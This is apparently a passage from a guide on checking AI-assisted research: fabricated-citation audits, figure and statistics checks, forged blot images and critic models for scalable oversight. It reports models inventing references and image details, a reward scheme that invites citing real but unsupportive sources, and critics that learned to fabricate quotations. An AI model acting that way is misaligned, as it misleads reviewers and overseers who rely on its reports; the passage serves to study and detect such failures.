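That experience led Topaz to study published papers. His team's audit took every paper added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, a total of 2,471,758 papers with about 125.6 million references. The check had four steps:

1. Keep the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number.
2. Retrieve the PubMed or Crossref record for each number and measure how closely its text matched the reference.
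3. Pass the mismatches through several filters, one of them a language model, to remove harmless differences such as abbreviated titles.
4. Search for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title found in any of them was a reference error, and a title found in none was a fabrication.

The team counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

There were so many references that a checker that wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the genuine ones would raise about 97,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 4,046 fabrications, only 4% of its flags would be right. Topaz told 林 that keeping false alarms low was the project's hardest technical problem. The team reported a precision of 91%, which would mean that about 360 of the 4,046 flags are wrong, or roughly one false alarm per 270,000 genuine references.

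False alarms are much less of a problem for someone who checks a single report. With 50 genuine references per report and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about one report in 20 would have a false alarm. Even at 2%, the reviewer would have to look up only one genuine reference per report by hand, on average. A strict checker is therefore a good choice for a single report, but not for a whole archive.

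The audit's miss rate is unknown. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team's validation estimated precision but not recall. The audit also left out about 28 million references without a PubMed number, which probably include many of the fabrications. A nonexistent paper has no PubMed number, so the audit could detect a citation to it only if a person or software had attached another paper's number. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but had given too little detail about its methods.

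Two of the audit's figures are easy to misread. The rise from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026 is in fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The share of papers affected was lower, at one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000, because some papers had several fabricated references. The other figure, 98.4%, is the share of affected papers on which publishers had taken no action by the time of the audit, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. Some of these papers were only weeks old, so their publishers had had little time to respond.

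Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, which makes spot checks unreliable. The average paper in the audit had about 50 references. If two of them are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has only a 19% chance of picking at least one. Software can check whether all 50 exist, so reviewers have little reason to rely on a sample for that.

### Comparing with the years before language models

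Zhao and colleagues avoided the false alarm problem by not judging whether individual references were invented. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed items that were not academic references and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search matched some of the rest.

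Some genuine references always remain unmatched, because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The researchers measured this share before language models were in wide use, when it was fairly stable, and treated any later increase as invention:

invented share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

They used a regression to make this comparison. The table shows the results for August 2025.

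| Archive | Main subjects | Estimated invented share | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

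Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained twice as many invented references in one month as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. The missing PubMed numbers probably explain much of the gap, and Topaz's filters may have removed some real fabrications along with the false alarms. But Zhao's subtraction is valid only if nothing else has raised the unmatched share since 2022. The larger estimate is probably closer to the true total, because it includes the references most likely to be invented. Topaz's count is better evidence about particular papers, because the team identified the references one by one.

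Zhao and colleagues could also have missed some invented references. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass if other authors had copied it.

The researchers also compared invented references with genuine ones. The invented references were 22% less likely to name an author with an existing publication record. When they did name a real researcher, that person tended to be more productive and more often cited than usual. They also listed fewer authors. These are average differences across thousands of references, and a genuine reference to a famous researcher working alone would match two of them. The differences may help a reviewer decide which references to look up first, but the reviewer still needs to look them up.

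Existing safeguards let most invented references through. The researchers examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past the moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. When the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. A journal's standing is also a poor guide to its rate of invented references. The rate was clearly higher in the least influential tenth of biomedical journals and clearly lower in the most influential tenth, but it followed no consistent pattern in between.

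### How often models invent references

Naser tested references as models produced them, before authors had a chance to remove the errors that published papers no longer contain. He asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, without requiring them to search the web. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures somewhat overstate how often the models invented references, because they count every reference that scored below 80, including probable matches that nearly always turned out to be real.

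Newer models were not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 (48.8%), while GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini (45.3%). All ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, probably because recent papers appeared less often in their training data. Naser puts the two rates at 74.1% and 55.0%. Both exceed the 42% for all references in the study, so they can't describe the same full set, but every model did worse on recent work. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

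Naser also tried to identify invented references without looking them up. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When one model cited the same work in at least two of its repeated answers, it was real 88.9% of the time. A small program using only the text of each reference could also distinguish real references from invented ones fairly well. Given one of each from a model whose references were not in its training data, it would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

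These filters can help someone decide what to check first, but they are a poor substitute for a database search, which takes about a second. Models tend to cite the same famous works, so a reviewer who kept only what three models cited would throw out many sound but obscure sources. Nearly one in 20 of the references the models had in common was still unconfirmed, and the models may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

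The best current models have largely stopped inventing references. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the references were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the test in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced fake references from the same prompts, but some other recent models still invented them.

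This improvement will take time to reach the literature. Biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, many authors use older or cheaper models, and references already in print stay there. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in their data, which end in 2025.

### Whether the source supports the claim

A model that searches the web can copy a reference from a real page, so the cited source exists. It can still cite that source for a claim the source doesn't make, as a chatbot did for the fictitious summit in the study by Oliveira and colleagues.

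Suppose the memo's cohort study existed and had followed patients for a year. It might report a standard deviation of 10 mmHg for the *change* in each patient's blood pressure and 16 mmHg for the readings themselves. The memo compares the readings of two groups, so it needs the 16. Every detail of the reference would be right, and a search of the article for "10 mmHg" would find the number. A checker would have to read the surrounding text and understand the trial's design to see that the citation didn't support the calculation.

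Software usually checks a cited claim by *passage retrieval*. It splits the source into short passages, finds the ones most similar to the claim, and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. Each step can fail. The full text may be behind a paywall, leaving only the abstract, which usually omits conditions and exceptions. The most similar passage may contradict the claim, since "the drug lowered blood pressure" and "the drug did not lower blood pressure" share nearly all of their words. The passage may also report someone else's finding, or a hypothesis rejected later in the paper.

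One clear passage is enough to show that a source supports a claim, but showing that it doesn't requires checking the whole text, including tables and appendices. A tool that finds no support may have retrieved the wrong passage, so the claims it flags need a second check.

Partial support is even harder to judge, because readers can reasonably disagree about it. For example, a study of men over 60 offers some support for a claim about adults. A result that holds for almost every case does not support a claim about every case, and one of First Proof's AI solutions failed because of that difference. Whether such a gap matters depends on the argument, so a reviewer has to understand both the source and the document that cites it.

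Zhao and colleagues think misused real sources are a bigger problem than invented ones, as does Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect" misused sources. Neither gives a count, so this is an expert judgment. It is plausible because a simple search exposes an invented reference, but automatic checks that a source exists and that its details are correct don't catch a misused one.

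A reviewer can make the third question easier by requiring the AI system to quote the exact sentence in the source that supports each important claim. Software can then catch invented quotations by searching the source for them. The reviewer reads the quoted sentence and the paragraph around it instead of searching the whole article, though a genuine quotation can still mislead out of context.

Even with this help, few people have time to check 50 citations. In a March 2026 paper, Hosseini and David Resnik, a specialist in research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, distinguished citations that a paper's conclusions depend on from those that don't. The memo's reference for the standard deviation is the first kind, because it supplies a number used in the formula. A reference for the remark that high blood pressure is common would not affect the sample size. Reviewers can have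 software look up every reference, then read the sources themselves for the few claims the decision depends on.

Developers who reward models for citing sources face the same problem. If the reward depends only on whether the reference exists, a model can earn it by citing a real paper on roughly the right subject. Training with an automatic lookup would then replace invented references with real ones that don't support the claim, which are harder to catch.

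### Retractions and rules

Editors disagree about what to do when a published paper cites a source that doesn't exist. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that such papers should be retracted, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper and retractions might make others check more carefully. Topaz and Resnik would base the decision on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on fabricated sources, and mentions one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. For one or two incidental references he prefers a correction, since many are probably honest mistakes.

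The case for retracting a paper over an invented reference is stronger if the reference is treated as evidence about the author's conduct, since nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist. If the question is whether the findings are true, correction is easier to justify, because deleting an incidental reference doesn't change them. An overseer deciding whether to use a document has more reason to ask whether its findings are true, but what the reference suggests about the author's conduct affects how closely to check everything else.

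Publishers also differ in how they handle suspicious references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts containing them back to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspicious. PLOS was still considering automatic screening, and doesn't treat every fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct implies intent. According to 李 and 梅, the *Science* journals already use automated checks and said they had found no fabricated references in their published papers. Topaz's team wants all publishers to run such checks before peer review. Topaz told 林 that the technology is ready and that the obstacles are cost and established routines.

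Preprint servers and conferences face the same problem with less time per paper. arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. In machine learning, GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, reported more than 50 invented references in papers for the ICLR 2026 conference and 100 in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to Zhao and colleagues. The two large audits can't show whether penalties work, because neither compared papers from before and after a rule change, and their data end in August 2025 and February 2026.

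An invented reference is also a reason to check the paper's real references more closely. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers were also more often to work by prominent authors than those in similar papers with no invented references. This suggests that language models chose many of the real sources as well, and the papers' authors may not have read those either.

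## Checking figures, tables and reported numbers

A reader can't tell from a chart alone whether it matches the data behind it. As *DEEPCHART* (2026) points out, any mistake in collecting or processing the numbers is no longer visible once software has drawn them. To check a chart, a reader has to recompute values, get the data, or look for numbers that contradict each other. Many of these checks take only a few minutes of arithmetic. Models can help, but on their own they rarely identify what is wrong with a figure. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and found that 61% of their reviews mentioned the faulty figure, but only about 3% explained the fault.

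### Common faults

The examples below imagine a report on the finished blood-pressure trial, except for the first, which comes from the trial memo.

| Fault | Example | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| The plot does not match its data | A curve shows 80% power at 32 patients per group | Recompute one point |
| The axis misleads | Bars for 150 and 145 mmHg start at 140, so one is twice as tall | Read the numbers on the axis |
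| A table's entries cannot produce its totals | Men average 142 mmHg, women 146 and everyone together 148 | An overall average must lie between the group averages |
| Text and figure disagree | The text says the drug group improved, but the chart shows the placebo group improving | Compare each claim with the figure it cites |
| A generated image serves as evidence | A photograph shows a laboratory result from an experiment that nobody ran | Ask for the original file |

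*Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) describes a simple program that catches some misleading axes by applying fixed rules to data about a chart's axes. It looks for truncated or inverted axes, uneven intervals between tick marks, and two different scales on one chart. It can't catch faults that depend on the chart's meaning. Some truncated axes are harmless. A bar chart should normally start at zero because a bar's length represents its value, but a line chart of blood pressure can reasonably start at 100.

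### Recomputing one point

The best point to recompute is the one the decision depends on. In the memo's power curve, this is where the dashed line meets the curve, at 32 patients per group.

1. The standard error of the measured difference is σ√(2/n) = 10 × √(2/32) = 2.5 mmHg.
2. The true difference of 5 mmHg is therefore 2 standard errors, while the test announces a difference only above 1.96.
3. The measured difference exceeds that threshold whenever chance lowers it by less than 0.04 standard errors, or raises it. The normal curve puts the probability of this at about 52%.

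An exact calculation gives slightly less. Either way, the power is far below 80%.

The AI system probably drew the curve from its own wrong formula. The table compares that curve with the correct one.

| Patients per group | Power from the memo's formula | Correct power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52% | 29% |
| 32 | 81% | 52% |
| 50 | 94% | 71% |
| 63 | 98% | 80% |

Both curves rise smoothly and level off near 100%, so the error can't be seen from their shape. They are almost identical at 200 patients per group, so recomputing a point there would not have exposed it.

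### Redrawing the chart from its data

If the data are available, a reviewer can replot them and compare the result with the original chart. This exposes swapped labels, missing series and altered values, but not errors in the data themselves.

Models are less reliable at this than plotting software. *VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 1,900 charts with planted flaws, such as a wrong value, two series with their data swapped, or an axis that cut off part of the data. The agents could use reference material such as the source table and plotting code, and could run new code and inspect the result. Without being told what was wrong, the best model fully repaired 47.4% of the charts. Most charts had two or three flaws and a full repair had to fix them all, so this percentage understates how often the model noticed that something was wrong.

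The researchers also included 300 correct charts, and the agents made unnecessary changes to some of them. A reviewer who wants a reliable chart should therefore replot the data instead of asking a model to correct the old chart.

### Testing whether a number is possible

Some reported numbers are impossible whatever the data were. Suppose a report says that 25 people answered a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7 and that their mean answer was 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. The nearest possible means are 86/25 = 3.44 and 87/25 = 3.48, so 3.47 must be an error.

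This is the *GRIM test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced. For N answers and a mean M with two decimal places, at least one whole number must lie in the range

(M − 0.005) × N ≤ total < (M + 0.005) × N.

For a mean of 3.47 from 25 people, the total must lie between 86.625 and 86.875, a range that contains no whole number. With 100 people, the range would be 346.5 to 347.5, and a total of 347 would fit. The test is useless for two-decimal means from 100 or more people, because every such mean passes. With 25 people, only a quarter of two-decimal values are possible, so a mean made up without using actual answers has about a 75% chance of failing.

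The same reasoning works for percentages. In a group of 32 patients, 15 patients are 47% and 16 are 50%, so a table that reports 48% has an error or leaves some patients out.

A related test, *GRIMMER*, checks standard deviations. Suppose the report gives a mean of 3.48, which is possible for the 25 people, and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.20. Their answers add up to 87, and the sum of the squared answers is 24 × SD² + 87²/25. For any SD that rounds to 1.20, this sum lies between 337.03 and 337.61. The answers are whole numbers, so the sum of their squares must be one too. No whole number lies in that range, so an SD of 1.20 is impossible.

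That conclusion assumes the authors used the usual formula for a sample, which divides by 24. If they divided by 25, as some software does, 1.20 would be possible. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied both tests to four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, made the same assumption throughout. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reports that the four papers contained at least 150 inconsistencies and impossible values.

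A third method, *SPRITE*, builds possible datasets that match the reported mean and standard deviation, so a person can judge whether they are realistic. Its results for another study from the same lab, on how many carrots young children ate, suggested that some children must have eaten at least 46. The lab eventually had 15 papers retracted.

Reviewers can also recompute a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. A difference of 5 mmHg with a standard error of 2.5 gives a p-value of about 0.05, so a report that gives 0.01 contains a mistake. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* compared p-values with the test results printed beside them in 16,695 articles that predate AI writing tools. About half of the articles had at least one mismatch, and 12.9% had one large enough to change whether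 the result counted as statistically significant.

### When an impossible number has an innocent explanation

The arithmetic of these tests is certain, but their assumptions may not hold. A mean of 3.47 would be possible if six of the 25 people had skipped the question, because 66/19 rounds to 3.47. It would also be possible if each person's score were the average of three whole-number ratings, because 260/75 rounds to 3.47.

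*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind. A critic found impossible means in experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the means possible. Ages cause similar false alarms, since researchers may record them in fractions of a year.

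The same commentary discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients that reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for groups of 40. No whole-number totals produce these means with normal rounding. But totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which become the reported values if the last digit is dropped instead of rounded. The journal later retracted the trial report after concerns about its data and p-values, so careless rounding was probably not its only problem.

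A reviewer who finds an impossible number should therefore ask how many people answered and how the authors calculated the score, then ask for the raw data. The data is worth requesting even when every number passes, because an AI system could invent 25 answers and correctly calculate their mean, and no test of the summary would detect this. Arithmetic also can't reveal what a report leaves out. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions.

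### Comparing figures with the text

A mismatch between a figure and the text is easy to confirm but can be hard to find. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects 384 inconsistencies that human reviewers noticed in 353 papers submitted to ICLR. Most involve a figure, a table or an equation. The benchmark presents them as four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score 25%.

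The best of 21 models, GPT-5, averaged 53.9%. On questions asking what the inconsistency was, it scored 64% with only the relevant excerpts and 47% with the whole paper. Eight experienced researchers who answered a small sample of these questions also did worse with the whole paper, scoring 65%, compared with 77.5% with only the excerpts.

Models could also exploit the wording of the options. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. The researchers then rewrote the options in a uniform data format, which reduced this to 34%. The human participants saw the original wording, so their scores are not directly comparable with GPT-5's.

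These questions reveal that an inconsistency exists. Zhang and colleagues asked six models for ordinary reviews of 31 complete papers from the same collection, without this hint. The models mentioned the faulty figure hardly more often than a similar figure nearby, so a mention is poor evidence that a model checked the figure. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the instructions or the input.

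| What the model received | Reviews that identified the inconsistency |
|---|---|
| The paper and a request for a review | 4.3% |
| An added instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The name of the faulty figure, but no hint that it was faulty | 20.4% |
| Its own shortlist of the three most important figures | 4.8% |

The instruction made no clear difference, but naming the figure did. The shortlist failed partly because it contained the faulty figure in only 34% of runs. With the figure named, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 45% of the inconsistencies and GPT-5 nano found none.

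The true rates are probably lower. Two model judges decided which reviews had succeeded, and when two of the researchers rechecked 19 of the successes from the first experiment, only ten were confirmed by both. The six models date from early 2026 or earlier.

The results suggest asking about one figure at a time and including the passages that cite it. Zhang and colleagues did not test doing this for every figure in a paper, which would give the model more chances to raise false alarms. The model also needs the figure as an image. In 20 of the papers, the evidence of an inconsistency was only in the drawing, such as an arrow pointing to the wrong box. Models given only the text found none of these inconsistencies in 120 reviews.

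But a model given images may not use them well. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on 145 planted errors. Together, they found fewer errors with the text and figures than with the text alone, although one did slightly better on invalid statistical claims when it had the figures. Neither model caught any of the errors in which the text reversed a trend.

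*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark, SPOT, built from 91 errors that authors acknowledged after publication. The errors come from 83 papers and include 27 duplicated or manipulated images and 18 mismatches between numbers in the text, tables and figures. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors, the highest share of any model tested, but only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error. It found none of the image duplications even in four attempts, while GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44% of them.

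Newer models do much better on part of this benchmark. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in equations and proofs. That test left out the image errors, so it doesn't show whether models have improved as much on those.

### Models that describe images they never received

A model can review a figure in detail without having received it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) asked models questions about images without supplying any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind evaluators often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from nonexistent medical images included heart attacks and skin cancer.

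A high score on a visual benchmark does not show that a model used the images. On six widely used tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. A small text-only model, trained on questions about chest X-rays, outscored both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark, using only patterns in the wording.

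If a file fails to upload, an overseer may receive a convincing review of a figure that the grader never saw. One way to test for this is to repeat the request without the figure, and then with a different figure of the same type. If the model's answer stays the same, it probably does not depend on the figure.

Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that its method stopped models from answering questions about blank images. The trained models refused to answer questions about some valid images, however. They also still sometimes accepted the wrong image when it was of the right kind, so the test with a different figure is still useful for them.

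### Generated images presented as evidence

In some fields, an image is the main evidence for a result. A *western blot*, for example, uses dark bands to show how much of a protein each sample contains. An image generator can now change those bands, and therefore the conclusion, in response to a written request.

For *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 published images of western blots and tumours and used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make a version of each that reversed the apparent result. Each altered version usually took five to ten attempts, and they discarded the failures. They then showed all 104 images to 24 researchers with PhD-level training who regularly reviewed papers with such images.

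The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the genuine images, so a flag was no evidence that an image was forged. The forgeries were the best of several attempts, as a determined forger's would be, so a careless author's might be easier to spot.

Specialists may do somewhat better with other kinds of image. *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, an earlier study, tested more than 800 participants on microscope images of tissue. Experts did better than novices but still could not reliably identify the generated images.

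Automatic detectors cannot reliably tell whether an image is genuine either. Given one forged and one genuine image, the best of the three detectors in the study by Luo and colleagues would rate the forgery as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three free detectors on 48 generated and 48 genuine blots. One, called "Is It AI?", caught 96% of the generated blots but also flagged 46% of the genuine ones. If a journal used it on 1,000 blots, ten of them generated, it would flag about 450 genuine blots along with nearly all of the generated ones.

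Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the original, uncropped images and check the information that cameras and instruments store in image files. They also advise reviewers to look for biological impossibilities, such as a protein band at the wrong weight or a tumour that grows too fast, instead of traces of editing. A forger could generate the originals too, but would have to keep many more details consistent. When an AI system writes the report, the overseer can also ask who ran the experiment and on which instrument, because an image is at best an illustration if nobody ran the experiment.

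### False alarms about tables and charts

Model graders also report faults that do not exist. Billa, Hu and Agarwal's *The false positive problem* (2026) describes a test by their employer, Reducto, which sells software that converts documents into data. They made images from 538 tables written in HTML, the code that web pages use, so each image was certain to match its code. They then made a second set with one planted error per table and asked seven models to judge both sets.

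The models often reported errors in tables whose image and code matched. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8. One table contained the misprint "Primany" in both the image and the code. Five models rejected the code on the grounds that the image read "Primary". They had apparently read the word that should have been there. A model could miss an error in the same way if it reads a misprinted number as the one it expects.

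Reducto has a commercial interest in this result, because false alarms by graders lower the scores of products like its own. But it has published the tables and prompts, and university researchers found a related weakness with charts. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on misleading charts and on corrected ones. All three read values and trends better than people do, but without hints in the prompt they struggled to tell whether a chart was misleading.

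Billa and colleagues report that false alarms fell when they asked about content, structure and formatting separately, though they give no figures. A reviewer can also require the grader to name the exact cell or axis and copy out the two values that supposedly conflict. A person can then check the claim by looking at one spot, and would see at once, for example, that the table does say "Primany".

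## Using AI models to check work beyond the reviewer's ability

Most of the checks described so far assume a reviewer who could have done the work, given enough time. A statistician can rederive the trial memo's formula, and a specialist can referee a proof in their own field. But AI systems already do some work that the available reviewer could not have done. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, gave a clinician and several AI models the same AI-written answers to difficult medical questions. The clinician correctly described the error in 34% of the wrong answers, while OpenAI's o3 did so in 80%. A panel of clinicians might have done better than one.

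*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Most proposed solutions use a second AI model to help the reviewer, and they work only if judging the output with that help is easier than producing it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production. The code reviewer in OpenAI's Codex comes close to being one.

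### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering the argument that people could not verify an advanced AI system's contributions to alignment research. Everyday examples support him. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

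John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to this intuition in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks it comes partly from computer science, where people study NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most experts believe that checking is easier than solving within NP, but that class includes only problems that are easy to check. Outside it, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

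Commenters on the post objected that a reviewer can choose what to accept. For example, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. The person who did the work can also make it easier to check. It is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, but if that person supplies the two primes, the reviewer only has to confirm that they are prime and multiply them.

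The reply in the same discussion was that a reviewer may face an adversary who looks for work that will fool the reviewer. Reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The *BMJ* experiments support this point, since referees missed about 70% of major errors.

One commenter then observed that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it has a particular one. Most of the methods below depend on this difference. The commenter had looked at some of the results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly do harm, and found that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out.

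If people couldn't recognise some flaws even when someone pointed them out, they would rarely notice that such flaws existed, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that there are none. Also, a reviewer who fixes every flaw that an AI system reports still doesn't know whether any remain.

A mistake in mathematics is consistent with both positions. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method failed. The error was hard to find, but other mathematicians could check Heawood's example.

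For embedded technical content, the two positions apply to different claims about the same item.

| Content | Usually easier to check than to produce | Often as hard to check as to produce, or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | One case where it fails | It holds in every case |
| Written proof | One particular step is wrong | No step is wrong |
| Code | One input makes it fail | No input makes it fail |
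| Citation | The quoted sentence is in the source | The author left out no contrary evidence |
| Data | Two reported numbers conflict | Nobody invented the data |

Christiano is mostly right about the middle column and Wentworth about the last. A machine-checked proof is an exception, because the kernel can confirm that every step is valid, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the author. Experimental design belongs mostly in the last column. *Tampered ML* (2026) reports that leading models miss many planted flaws in machine-learning experiments, and that sometimes nobody can tell which of two designs is sounder without running both.

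### Models that write critiques

A critique model moves the reviewer's task from the last column towards the middle one:

1. A model produces an answer.
2. A second model, the *critic*, lists specific suspected errors and says where they are.
3. The reviewer checks each suspected error and decides whether to accept the answer.

Suppose the trial memo proposed a complicated design that nobody at the hospital could analyse. A critic might point out that the script uses 1.645, the constant for a one-sided test, in a two-sided trial. Someone who could not have derived the design could still confirm this error from a textbook. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument for using critics on large programs.

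Leike worked on two early experiments at OpenAI. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into AI-written programs and described the bugs as if they had just found them. On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to people's in 63% of cases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note another finding from 2022: larger models produced work that was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. The method can keep up with better models only if their skill as critics increases at least as much as the difficulty of criticising their work.

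Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, in a separate role, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see everything, judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after reading only the solver's case, a setup researchers call *consultancy*. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

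They measured the judge with *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. An F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). A judge that approves everything gets a low macro-F1 because it recognises no wrong solutions.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with critic (points) | Judge's own checking, without critic | Judge's own checking, with critic |
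|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge had worked something out for itself in the correct verdicts the researchers examined. In the first three pairings, the critic cut the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the false alarm rate. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

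Before relying on a critic, an overseer can test whether the critic, working alone, classifies known right and wrong answers better than the reviewer does, and whether the reviewer checks what the critic reports. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all of the tasks had answers that a program could verify.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference to the judge's scores. On the code problems, a second solver that argued for its own answer in place of the critic did not help, so the gain did not come just from using more computing power.

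### Critics that invent faults

Critic models, including CriticGPT, raise false alarms, as other model graders do. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

How often critics invent faults seems to depend on what they are rewarded for. The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues were not trained to win arguments, and they mostly erred by approving wrong answers. In the training experiments described below, critics were rewarded for persuading a judge that a solution was wrong, and some learned to fabricate quotations.

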